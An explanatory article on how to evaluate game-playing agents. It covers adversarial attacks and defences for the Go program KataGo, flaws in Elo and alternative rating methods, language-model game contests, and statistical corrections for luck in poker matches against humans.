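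Timbers and colleagues suggest measuring a program's strength by how much training an attacker needs to beat it. Unlike exploitability, this would distinguish a strong program with one hidden flaw from one that always resigns. But the chess result shows that training can also stall because of the attacker's starting point.

### The attack on KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program created by David Wu. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search then checks the suggestions. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, the number of times the search visits a position before choosing a move. KataGo learned mainly by playing itself, and in 2022 it was the strongest publicly available Go program.

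In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained attackers against a frozen KataGo network from that year. The attackers could submit any position to the network and receive its output, but had no access to its weights. They trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger versions and longer searches as they improved.

The first attacker was trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against it when KataGo played without search. The attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under computer scoring. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing when doing so could change the result, and trained a new attacker.

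The second attacker won by capturing stones. In Go, a player captures a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones with a ring, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo could escape by capturing the small group inside, as an amateur would, but it misjudges the danger until it is too late to save the ring.

This attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% at 10 million visits. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs, so its victories depend on a specific weakness in KataGo.

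The attack also won games against other strong Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out themselves. Players can exploit the weakness without the many queries to a copy of KataGo that were needed to find it.

In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains that rules of thumb for judging whether a group is safe usually work but fail when the group forms a loop. Such groups are rare in KataGo's self-play, so the network was trained on few examples that would correct the mistake.

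### Three attempts at a defence

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each. All the attackers below used 600 visits a move. The last column compares each attacker's total training compute, including any inherited from an earlier attacker, with the defender's.

| Defence | New attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute, as a share of the defender's |
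|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Same ring attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Larger ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Same larger ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth-round attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
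| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Same ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Same fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Different network design | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

KataGo's developers built the first defence. From December 2022, they started a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from hand-made positions based on the ring attack. The resulting program never lost to Wang and colleagues' original attacker. Tseng and colleagues report in their introduction that training the attacker further raised its win rate from 0% to 92%, with 8% of the compute used for the defence. They do not give the defender's search budget for that figure. In their detailed results, win rates against the same defence range from 27% to 91%, depending on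 the attacker and the search budget.

The gift attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, expecting to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and a group KataGo had treated as dead survives. The mistake is strange because KataGo trained with this rule and its network's input marks the moves it forbids. More search helped KataGo more against the gift attack than against the ring attacks.

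In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the new ring attack to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attacker's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% at 512 visits, and the ring attacker's from 65% to 3% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring attacker, starting from an older one. The extra training took 293 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), or 0.7% of the GPU-days used to train KataGo. The new attacker won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits.

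For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. At a moderate search budget, the final defender rarely lost to any attacker it had trained against. But the ninth-round attacker, which trained against the finished defender, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits. This attacker almost always lost at 4,096 visits.

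This defence also took a lot of compute. Training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender to resist them, which limited how many attacks the defender could practise against. The defence also seems to have made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. When both sides used 4,096 search visits, the defender lost 66% of its games to the undefended version it started from.

The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which mostly combines information from neighbouring points, and Wu had suggested that this might explain its trouble with large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a transformer, which can directly relate distant parts of the board. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. The original ring attacker beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits without retraining, and a retrained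 version won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

The weakness can therefore occur without a convolutional network. However, this attack took a lot of compute. The 467% includes training the original attacker, but the retraining alone took about 73% as much compute as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since a program that plays only against itself is unlikely to explore positions that it misjudges.

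### KataGo since the attacks

The weakness has become harder to exploit, but nobody has shown that it is gone. In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still calls the underlying problem "unsolved", because ring positions vary in so many ways that added examples cannot cover them all.

Combining convolutional and transformer layers in one network may help. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested this design and reduced the network's mean squared error in recognising circular patterns from 2.58 to 1.07. The network also defended better against the existing ring attacker. However, the first two KataGo defences also succeeded against existing attackers, then lost to attackers trained specifically against them.

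KataGo has changed a great deal since Tseng and colleagues attacked it. The contributor hzy and the company ZhiziGo provided strong new networks in March and April 2026, and the project released a transformer-based design later in the year. AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. Nobody appears to have published a trained attack on these networks. KataGo's website rates them only by their games against other KataGo networks, which may all share the weakness.

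### Attackers in game development

Game developers can use attackers as training partners as well as testers. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) describes league training, in which a main agent practises against a pool of opponents. The pool includes exploiters, each trained to beat one version of the main agent. The main agent then learns to resist them, much as KataGo learned to resist its attackers over the nine rounds.

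A league requires a very large amount of training because each exploiter must be trained separately. The paper proposes an exploiter that learns from less data. Its authors tested this exploiter in noughts and crosses, Connect 4 and the Atari game *Boxing*, and then ran a complete league in *For Honor*, a commercial fighting game. They used a test environment, so the experiment shows that a studio can train opponents this way in a modern game, but not how those opponents fare against paying players.

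### When the agent learns during the attack

All the attacks on KataGo were trained against a network that stayed the same. That is realistic for a program that people download and run, but an adaptive agent would learn from the games it lost. Tseng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a similar defense for Go programs: updating the defender while attackers are still looking for a weakness. The changes made to KataGo after the first attacks suggest that an update can quickly fix a known weakness and still leave a similar one.

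Learning can also create new weaknesses. Shen and How (2022), in *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, tested this with simulated robots whose body parts had two competing controllers, an agent that earned points for moving the robot forward and an opponent that earned points for moving it backward. They first trained an exploiter against the agent, then froze the exploiter. The agent adapted to this exploiter using ten recorded episodes of play, while a second exploiter kept training against the changing agent.

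They scored each method relative to two reference agents. One trained directly against the first exploiter and scored 1 for adaptation and 0 for robustness. The other trained only against a varied pool of opponents and scored 0 for adaptation and 1 for robustness. The table gives results for two robots, a swimmer and a four-legged "ant".

| Method | Adaptation (swimmer, ant) | Robustness (swimmer, ant) |
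|---|---|---|
| Learn a model of the opponent | 0.67, 0.76 | −0.92, −0.60 |
| Learn a model, but keep it close to the pool | 0.50, 0.60 | 1.01, 0.79 |

The first method looks better when tested only against the frozen exploiter, but it did worse than either reference agent against the exploiter that kept learning. The size of the second method's advantage is less certain, because Shen and How chose its settings using results against both exploiters. The experiment also covers only two simulated robots.

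The result of an attack on a learning agent depends on how long the attack lasts. For example, after 100 rounds against the 20/20/60 player, the throw-counting program from the first section would lose to constant paper for about 40 rounds and then win every round. A tester who stopped the attack after 40 rounds would report that the attacker gained 1 point a round. After 80 rounds the attacker's average would be about zero, and after 400 it would be a loss of about 0.8 points a round.

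A tester can remove some of this ambiguity by resetting the agent's memory to the same starting point before each match. The agent's strategy still changes during the match, but its update rule stays fixed, and the attacker can practise on whole matches. This takes many more games than attacking a frozen strategy. If the agent learns over 1,000 games, each practice attempt takes 1,000 games. The attacker also has to predict how the agent's strategy will change, while Wang and colleagues' attackers could consult a network that never changed.

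Resetting also gives the attacker an advantage that a real opponent may lack. An attacker who can copy the agent can rehearse an attack until it works and then use it once, while one who can reach only the live agent has to experiment in games that the agent remembers.

### Reporting what the attacker had

An attacker's win rate means little without knowing the attacker's access to the program and its compute budget, and no standard budget exists. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring a program's robustness by the least compute needed to train an attacker that beats it at a chosen rate while using no more search than the program does. Testers can only put an upper limit on this amount, because someone may later find an attack that needs less compute.

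How much compute an attacker needs depends on its access to the program. An attacker who can copy the program's weights can win half its games with no training, by playing the copy against the original. An attacker who has to train an equal program from scratch may need as much compute as the developers used. Unless the level of access is stated, a 50% win rate could have taken either no training or as much compute as building the program.

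An attacker's training compute as a percentage of the defender's can also be misleading. The attacker that beat the May 2024 version of KataGo used 9% counting the training it inherited from an earlier attacker, and 0.7% without it. The higher figure applies to someone starting from nothing, and the lower one to someone who downloads the earlier attacker. The percentage for the attack on the transformer program is high partly because that program had so little training.

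An attacker's win rate also depends on how much the defender searches. Tseng and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly a program's results against an attacker improve as it searches more, and comparing this with its improvement against a fixed copy of itself. The new attacker trained against the second defence won 81% of its games, but only 4% when the defender searched eight times as much. The win rates of the strongest ring attackers fell more slowly than a copy of the defender's would have, so the defenders needed more search to beat these poor players than to beat copies of themselves.

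For a learning agent, the tester would also have to report how many games the attacker played against the live agent, whether the agent's memory was reset, and how many attempts failed before one succeeded. A tester who tries twenty attackers and reports the best needs to confirm its win rate in new matches, because the best of twenty results is partly luck.

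## Tournaments and ratings

Most programs play in tournaments against whoever else entered, and never face an attacker trained specifically to beat them. An adaptive agent can keep learning during a tournament, so the results show how it performs while it adapts. But they apply only to those entrants and that organiser's rules, and changing either can reorder the ranking.

### Forty-three programs playing rock-paper-scissors

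The rock-paper-scissors benchmark of Lanctot and colleagues grew out of two contests that Darse Billings ran in the early 2000s. Its 43 programs include 25 contest entries and 18 programs that filled out the field, some deliberately weak. Entrants knew there would be weak players, so throwing at random, which only breaks even, was a poor way to win.

Dan Egnor's Iocainebot won the first contest. It predicts the opponent's next throw in several ways, such as counting past throws or finding earlier stretches of play that match the most recent one. From each prediction it derives six strategies. One beats the predicted throw, another beats an opponent who has anticipated that reply, and so on. Iocainebot then plays whichever strategy would have done best so far. Andrzej Nagorko's Greenberg added more predictors to this design and won the second contest.

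Lanctot and colleagues played 1,000 matches of 1,000 rounds each between every pair of programs. They measured each program's population return, which is its average points per match against an opponent drawn at random from the 43. Exact exploitability is infeasible to compute for programs that learn over 1,000 rounds, so they instead used the program's average loss per match to whichever of the 43 beats it by the most. The combined score is the population return minus that loss.

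| Program | Population return (rank) | Worst average loss to any of the 43 | Combined score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.15 (1) | 3.65 | 284.50 (1) |
| Iocainebot | 255.00 (2) | 5.00 | 250.00 (2) |
| Phasenbott | 232.25 (3) | 111.71 | 120.54 (7) |
| Halbot | 212.43 (4) | 176.23 | 36.20 (15) |
| Biopic | 196.36 (6) | 36.66 | 159.70 (3) |
| Random player | 0.23 (27) | 1.20 | −0.96 (17) |

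Phasenbott is third on return but seventh on the combined score, which weights return and worst-case loss equally. Nothing in the game requires equal weights. If a point of worst-case loss counted for less than about 0.48 points of return, Phasenbott would stay third. If it counted for two points of return, Phasenbott would fall to thirteenth. Greenberg and Iocainebot keep the top two places under any sensible weighting because they do well on both measures.

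No opponent can beat the random player in the long run, so its worst loss of 1.20 is the unluckiest of 43 averages. In another of Lanctot and colleagues' tests, with fewer matches per average, random play appeared to lose 9.31. Greenberg's 3.65 is therefore close to the lowest figure this test can produce.

For most programs, the larger problem is that an opponent outside the pool could beat them by more than any opponent in it. Lanctot and colleagues trained eight attackers against each program and kept the best result. These results averaged 420.3 points a match, while the best opponent in the pool won an average of 316.1, about three quarters as much. For most programs, the best opponent in the pool won between half and all of what the best attacker won. If the share was half for Phasenbott, using the attacker's result would cut its combined score from about 121 to about 9. Even 420.3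 is only a lower bound on how much the programs could lose, because training may not find the strongest attacker.

Lanctot and colleagues also entered their own learning agents. The best one reached a combined score of 247.02, just behind Iocainebot, after training against the same 43 programs it was scored on. Such training can raise scores considerably. In a separate experiment, a neural network won about 220 points a match against opponents it had trained on, but only 120 to 130 against programs left out of its training.

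The 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, an old language model, had a population return of 201 without any training on the game. Two thirds of its points came from six of the 43 opponents, including one that always throws rock and one that cycles through the three throws in order. It lost on average to Greenberg, Iocainebot and Phasenbott. A return of 201 mostly shows that a player can beat very predictable opponents, and an organiser could raise or lower it by adding or removing such opponents.

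### What an Elo rating assumes

Most contests publish a rating instead of an average score, and the usual choice is Elo, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player i has a rating $r_i$, and the predicted chance that i beats j is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

A 100-point lead corresponds to a 64% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead to a 91% chance. After each game, the winner takes points from the loser in proportion to how unlikely the result was.

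A single rating per player cannot represent a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. A would need a higher rating than B, B a higher one than C, and C a higher one than A, which is impossible. If all three pairs play equally often, the ratings end up equal, and the rating formula gives each player a 50% chance of winning every game.

If a second copy of C enters the tournament, B gains another opponent that it usually beats, and A gains another that it usually loses to. B's rating settles about 144 points above A's. The formula then gives B a 70% chance of beating A, although no player has changed and A still wins 90% of their games.

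The schedule can distort ratings even more. The table shows where the ratings settle, shifted so that they average zero.

| Games played | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every pair equally often, with a copy of C | −72 | +72 | 0 |
| Only A against B and B against C | +382 | 0 | −382 |
| Only B against C and C against A | −382 | +382 | 0 |

In the third row, A finishes 764 points above C, although C would beat A nine times in ten if they ever met. *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) uses schedules of this kind to prove that if the true win rates do not fit Elo's formula, at least two schedules lead to different long-run ratings. It also proves that each fixed schedule leads to only one set of ratings, provided the games connect all the players. The fact that ratings have stopped changing is therefore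 no evidence that they are right. Many sites also pair players by their current ratings, so the ratings affect the schedule that produces them. Hamilton and colleagues say this helps explain earlier findings that ratings may never settle when players are paired this way.

Win rates can fail to fit the Elo formula even without a cycle, because the formula requires the odds to multiply. If A beats B three times as often as it loses, and B does the same against C, then A must beat C nine times as often as it loses. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where the odds don't multiply. A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52%, and A beats C 90%. With one copy of each player, the formula gives A about a 78% chance of beating C. The paper reports that this drops to 63% with ten copies of B.

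Elo can also put players in the wrong order. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, describe three players. The first narrowly beats both of the others, and the second easily beats the third. Suppose the first wins 60% of games against each opponent and the second wins 95% against the third. When every pair plays equally often, Elo ranks players by their average scores. The second player averages 67.5% and the first only 60%, so the second gets the higher rating despite losing to the first. Elo ratings from such a contest therefore depend on the choice of entrants just as much as population return does.

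### Ratings that copies cannot change

A fair rating should not change when someone enters a duplicate agent. One way to ensure this is Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2018. It chooses the mixture of opponents by solving a game, instead of using whichever agents entered. In this game, two imaginary players each pick an agent to play for them, and an agent's rating is its average result against an equilibrium mixture of agents. In the cycle above, the equilibrium mixture is one third each of A, B and C. If a copy of C enters, the two copies share C's third, and every rating stays at zero.

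That method works only for two-player zero-sum games. The deviation ratings of Marris and colleagues extend it to any number of players and to games where interests partly coincide. They start from a coarse correlated equilibrium, a possibly coordinated plan for everyone's play from which no player expects to gain by committing to one fixed strategy instead. The rating of strategy a′ for player p is the average change in p's payoff from making that switch:

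$$r_p(a') = \sum_a \sigma^*(a)\,\bigl[G_p(a', a_{-p}) - G_p(a)\bigr]$$

Here σ* is the plan, G is the payoff and $a_{-p}$ is what the other players play. Ratings are never above zero, and a rating far below zero means that switching to that strategy would greatly reduce a player's payoff.

A game usually has many such plans. The method picks one that minimizes the largest of these changes, fixes the ratings that reach this maximum, and repeats the step for the remaining strategies. Copies have no effect because repeating a number in a list doesn't change the largest number, though it can change the average.

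For adaptive agents, this protection has a serious drawback. Suppose a new agent breaks even with A, B and C but wins every game against a weak player D, whom A, B and C beat only 60% of the time. D gets no weight in the equilibrium, so the new agent gets the same rating as A, B and C. Exploiting weak opponents is the main reason to adapt, yet in zero-sum games an agent can get no credit for it under ratings of this kind. In the extreme case, where one agent beats all the others, Nash averaging rates every agent only on its games against that one. In their paper on voting, Lanctot and colleagues object that Nash averaging discards much of the available data and can be very sensitive to which agents take part.

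Duplicate opponents are also sometimes informative. If a poker program will mostly meet players who call too often, a pool full of such players predicts its earnings better than an equilibrium mixture does. With a rating that ignores copies, the tester can't give an opponent more weight by repeating it.

### Counting opponents as voters

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues prefer to evaluate agents with voting methods. They treat each task or game as a voter that ranks the agents, then combine the rankings with a voting rule, so scores on different tasks don't have to be on the same scale. The tester still has to choose a rule. Some rules always pick the agent that beats every other agent in a head-to-head majority vote, if there is one. Others guarantee that if two separate groups of voters agree on a winner, the merged group picks the same one. No deterministic rule can guarantee both.

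They recommend maximal lotteries, which do use randomness. This method treats the margins between agents as payoffs in a zero-sum game and solves the game for an equilibrium. The method has both properties and is unaffected by copies of an agent. To get a full ranking, they remove the winners and solve again for the remaining agents. This places agents in a cycle together in one group.

However, voting ignores the size of each win, as Marris and colleagues point out. In the Chinchilla results, the 70-billion-parameter model had a population return of 201.0 and the 7-billion-parameter model 198.6. But if each of the 43 opponents votes for the model that scored more against it, the larger model wins by 27 votes to 16. The averages were close mainly because of one opponent, Inocencio, against which the smaller model scored 411 points more. Voting keeps one such result from dominating, but it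 also gives equal weight to the opponent ZQ_Move, against which the smaller model scored only a tenth of a point more. Each score is an average of only ten matches, so some of these votes are due to luck.

### How common are cycles?

Elo could still be good enough if real players rarely form cycles. Bertrand and colleagues tested this on 4.7 million chess games between strong players on the website Lichess and 1.7 million tournament games of StarCraft II. They gave each player two numbers, a strength and a consistency. The stronger player is always the favourite, and the more consistent the two players are, the more reliably the favourite wins. These two numbers let them rank the three players in their example correctly.

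When Bertrand and colleagues kept only pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, the fitted model contained no cycles. The StarCraft data looked less orderly, even with more than 200 games per pair. They conclude that both games are transitive in practice, and that Elo's real weakness is its assumption about odds.

The evidence is narrower than that conclusion. People who meet 80 times on a chess website tend to be of similar strength, and the model captures only the main pattern in the results. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues cite other work that did find cycles in human chess and among Go programs. Whether cycles appear depends on the players as well as the game. Bertrand and colleagues list Go among the games usually considered transitive, but the attacker from the previous section beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. That attacker was designed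 to beat KataGo, and a pool of ordinary players can look perfectly transitive until someone adds such a player.

### Rules that matter when agents learn

If A is an adaptive agent, its chance of beating B depends on what A remembers when the match starts. Everything so far has treated that chance as a fixed number. For example, suppose the bot that plays to beat its opponent's most frequent throw faces one opponent who always throws rock and another who always throws scissors, for 1,000 rounds each.

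| What the bot remembers | Against constant rock | Against constant scissors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory wiped between matches | +1,000 | +998 | +1,998 |
| Memory kept, rock player first | +1,000 | −1,000 | 0 |
| Memory kept, scissors player first | 0 | +998 | +998 |

The same program can score anywhere from 0 to 1,998 against the same opponents, depending on the order in which it meets them. A better program would notice that its opponent had changed, but only if the rules let it see the opponent's name or it could infer the change from the play. Billings's contests started every match afresh and hid the opponent's identity, so the order had no effect. But this meant they could not measure whether a program does better the second time it meets an opponent, which may be what a user of an adaptive agent wants to know.

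A program can still recognise opponents whose names are hidden. Lanctot and colleagues trained a neural network on games between 30 of the programs and had it predict the throws of the other 13 when they played each other. It was right 55.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, so programmers working separately had built similar habits into their programs. In another experiment, they trained a network both to identify its opponent and to win. Against unfamiliar programs, it earned 11 to 16 more points a match than a network trained only to win.

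Entrants can also collude by submitting a second program that recognises the first and loses to it on purpose. Suppose a 44th program played randomly against everyone except Phasenbott, which it recognised within a few rounds and then let win. Phasenbott's population return would rise to about 249.5, just enough to overtake Iocainebot for second place.

The length of a match determines what share of it an agent spends learning. Li and Huang's cautious poker agent, for example, tried to exploit far more of its subtly flawed opponents in long matches than in short ones. In a contest with short matches, it would look barely different from a program that never adapts. Long matches favour agents that learn slowly and thoroughly. A tester can't say which length is more correct without knowing how long real encounters last.

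Poker contests also need long matches because of luck. At the standard deviation quoted earlier for limit hold'em, luck still typically shifts the average over 20,000 hands by about 42 millibets a hand. Contests often reduce luck by dealing the same cards twice with the seats swapped, as the poker ladder run by Softmax does with consecutive pairs of hands. An agent that knew this rule and remembered its cards from the first hand could work out its opponent's cards in the second. Contests therefore have to stop agents from linking the two hands. One way is to replay the whole match with the agents' memory wiped, but each agent then has to learn about its opponent from scratch twice.

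### Contests between language models

In August 2025, Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data-science competitions, and Google DeepMind opened Game Arena with a chess knockout between eight language models. OpenAI's o3 won it with 4–0 victories over Kimi K2, o4-mini and Grok, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*. Twelve straight wins are unlikely to be luck, but they came against only three opponents. Knockout results also depend heavily on the pairings. If A, B and C from the cycle played a knockout, whoever skipped the first round would win the event 82% of the time.

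The official ranking uses an all-play-all schedule instead of the knockout. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* says that every model plays every other more than a hundred times, and that the software connecting the models to the games is open source. With this schedule, the ranking no longer depends on who meets whom, though the choice of entrants still matters. If a company enters several closely related models, they can act much like copies.

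In February 2026, Game Arena added heads-up no-limit hold'em and Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to work out through conversation which players are secretly werewolves. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash then held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf. The chess table uses Elo, and the Werewolf table uses an "Equilibrium Rating", apparently a game-theoretic rating, which suits a team game better than Elo does.

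Kelly writes that poker requires models to adapt to their opponents' playing styles. The ranking can measure this only if models can read their earlier hands against the same opponent, and neither announcement specifies whether they can. If each hand starts with an empty record, a model can only use general knowledge of how players behave, however many hands it plays.

Other contests differ on this point. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, 17 models play 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables, and the text a model has to read can exceed 100,000 tokens (word fragments). GPT 5.2 had the highest rating, 1131.8. A model's result may partly reflect how well it handles very long records, and it also depends on which other models are at its table. dev.fun's poker arena starts each run in a fresh, isolated environment and requires 20,000 hands before a program can win prizes. It also publishes the best programs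 as opponents that anyone can challenge, so later entrants can study them.

In some contests, language models write programs that play for them. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues had models write poker programs for a six-player tournament, which a program by Claude 4 Sonnet won. In *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026), each model has an hour to write a StarCraft program in C++ and improve it through practice games. Much of the adapting happens in that hour, before the tournament begins.

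McPheeters's tournament had 62 entrants and six games per pair, or about 11,300 games. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were practically tied for first in September 2026. Language models wrote 50 of the entrants, five per model, and the other 12 were nine human-written programs and three simple demonstration programs. A model's published score is its expected win rate against those 12, but the Elo ratings come from all the games, so its results against other models' programs affect the score too. The practice opponents are also nine human-written and three demonstration programs, apparently the same 12. The scores may therefore overstate how well the models' programs would do against unfamiliar opponents, as happened with the rock-paper-scissors network. McPheeters reports the average of each model's five programs, so a model is not judged on one lucky attempt.

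Another way to remove the influence of the pool is to have everyone play the same opponent. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) presents a public test in which every program plays heads-up no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, which approximates equilibrium play. Copies, cycles and schedules therefore cannot affect the scores. GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot, previously the strongest publicly available opponent, by about 0.19 big blinds a hand. The test also adjusts each result for luck without changing the expected average. But a near-equilibrium opponent has few weaknesses to exploit, so a program that never adapts can score as well as one that would win far more from ordinary players.

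## Matches and experiments with human players

The direct way to find out how a program does against people is to have people play it. People can also test a program in ways a fixed pool of opponents cannot, by bluffing, comparing notes, and changing their play when they notice a weakness or start to lose.

How well people play depends partly on the program they face. *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* (Sundvall and Dyson, 2022) reports experiments in which people played rock-paper-scissors against computer opponents. Participants learned to beat exploitable opponents, even when this meant dropping a throw that had just won or repeating one that had just lost. Against unexploitable opponents, they played almost at random. A recording of someone's play against one program is therefore a poor substitute for that person when testing a different program.

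In a small game, testers can score each decision instead of counting wins. In *Cognitive Models in Cybersecurity* (2020), people played as attackers against computer agents for 50 rounds, and in some conditions a different agent took over after round 30. The researchers recorded how often the agent chose the response most likely to win. It had four responses, so random play would choose the best one 25% of the time. In full-size poker, nobody can calculate the best response to a person, so testers have to count winnings.

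### Luck

Counting winnings takes many hands because luck has to average out. Suppose the standard deviation of a single hand is s and the program's true edge is d. The 95% margin of error shrinks to the size of the edge after

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\, s}{d}\right)^2$$

hands. With a standard deviation of 10 big blinds a hand and an edge of 0.05, that is 392², or about 154,000 hands. Even then, the program has only about an even chance of a statistically clear win, because half the time its average will fall below its true edge. An 80% chance takes about 314,000 hands. In the match between Libratus and four professionals in 2017, the players got through about 6,000 hands a day between them. At that pace, 154,000 hands would take 26 days.

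In an earlier match, in 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands against a program called Claudico and won by more than 0.09 big blinds a hand, which professionals consider a huge margin. Yet Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) point out in *AIVAT* that the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

Their method, AIVAT, estimates how much of each result was luck and subtracts it:

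$$\text{adjusted result} = \text{result} - \sum \bigl[v(\text{what happened}) - \text{average } v(\text{what could have happened})\bigr]$$

Here v is a rough estimate of how good a situation is for the program. The sum covers every deal of the cards and every random choice by a player whose strategy the tester knows, usually the program.

Suppose a program is equally likely to get a good card or a bad one. It wins 10 chips with the good card and loses 4 with the bad one, so its true average is 3. The tester estimates the good card's value at 3 and the bad card's at −1, for an average of 1. The adjusted results are 10 − (3 − 1) = 8 and −4 − (−1 − 1) = −2. They still average 3 but are closer together. With perfect estimates of 10 and −4, both adjusted results would be exactly 3, and one hand would be enough to find the true average.

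The corrections average zero even if the estimates are bad, because the tester knows the true probability of each card and each of the program's actions. Bad estimates remove less luck but don't favour either side. The human cannot see the program's cards and would have bet the same way whatever they were, so AIVAT also averages the result over all the hands the program could have held, weighted by how likely each one was given the program's play.

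In Burch and colleagues' test on a million simulated hands of no-limit hold'em, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation from about 13 big blinds a hand to about 4. This cuts the number of hands needed by a factor of ten, so the 154,000 hands in the example would become about 15,000. With an adaptive program, the tester also has to record the probabilities the program used at the time, because a later version would use different ones. AIVAT can't correct for having too few people, so 15,000 hands against one professional still show only how the program does against that professional.

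The tester must also choose the value estimates before seeing the results. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) shows why, using 10,000 hands that Pluribus played against professionals. Pluribus lost chips overall, and the evidence that it was the better player came from AIVAT. When Kim and Sandholm tuned the estimates to make the results vary as little as possible, all 14 players appeared to win more than 2 big blinds a hand, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. They could also tune the estimates to make the same player look like a certain winner or a certain loser. They stress that the original Pluribus results were correct.

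Kim and Sandholm also found that giving less weight to hands with uncertain estimates reduced the number of hands needed by up to 43%. However, this weighting may bias the result, so a tester has to decide whether needing fewer hands justifies losing AIVAT's guarantee of an unbiased result.

### Who may adapt during the match

Libratus won its match by 0.147 big blinds a hand over 120,000 hands. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm give a probability of 0.0002 that luck would produce such a result, if the hands are treated as independent and identically distributed. This assumption is doubtful because both sides changed how they played during the 20-day match.

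The professionals compared notes every day to find weaknesses in Libratus. One of them, Jimmy Chou, said that any weakness they found was gone the next day (Spice and Allen, 2017, *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player*). Sandholm said that the overnight repairs covered the three most important holes (Carnegie Mellon University, *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*). He added that the professionals became more aggressive early in each hand, probably to avoid the later betting rounds, where Libratus had an advantage.

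According to published totals, Libratus led by $459,154 after nine days and 49,240 hands, or about 0.093 big blinds a hand. It finished $1,766,250 ahead, so it won about 0.185 big blinds a hand over the remaining days. The patches may have doubled its win rate, but the professionals may also have tired or chosen worse tactics, or the increase could have been luck. The reported significance implies a standard deviation of about 14 big blinds a hand, so luck alone would typically shift the difference between the two parts of the match by about 0.08, close to the actual difference of 0.09.

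The match is strong evidence that Libratus, with its nightly patches, was better than these four professionals under these conditions. It doesn't show how the first day's version would have done against people who had 20 days to study it. To find out, a tester could have used an unpatched copy at some of the tables and compared the results.

The prize money may also have affected how the players adapted. Each professional was guaranteed $20,000, and the remaining $120,000 was divided according to how much better each did than the worst of the four. A player who discovered a weakness therefore had a financial reason to keep it secret. The four shared their findings anyway, but a less friendly group might have been easier for Libratus to beat.

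### Equal conditions

The result of a match between a person and a program also depends on what each side can see and do. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) list seven ways the conditions can differ.

| Criterion | Example of a difference |
|---|---|
| Input | A program reads the health of every visible unit at once, while a person has to click on each one |
| Output | A program names an action and its target directly, while a person needs keys and a mouse |
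| Experience | A program can practise for far more games than a person |
| Knowledge | A chess program can look up stored openings during a game |
| Computing power | A program can try out thousands of future moves, while a person may not use a second board |
| Psychology | People get tired and nervous |
| Common sense | People can guess that coins are good and fire is dangerous in a game they have never played |

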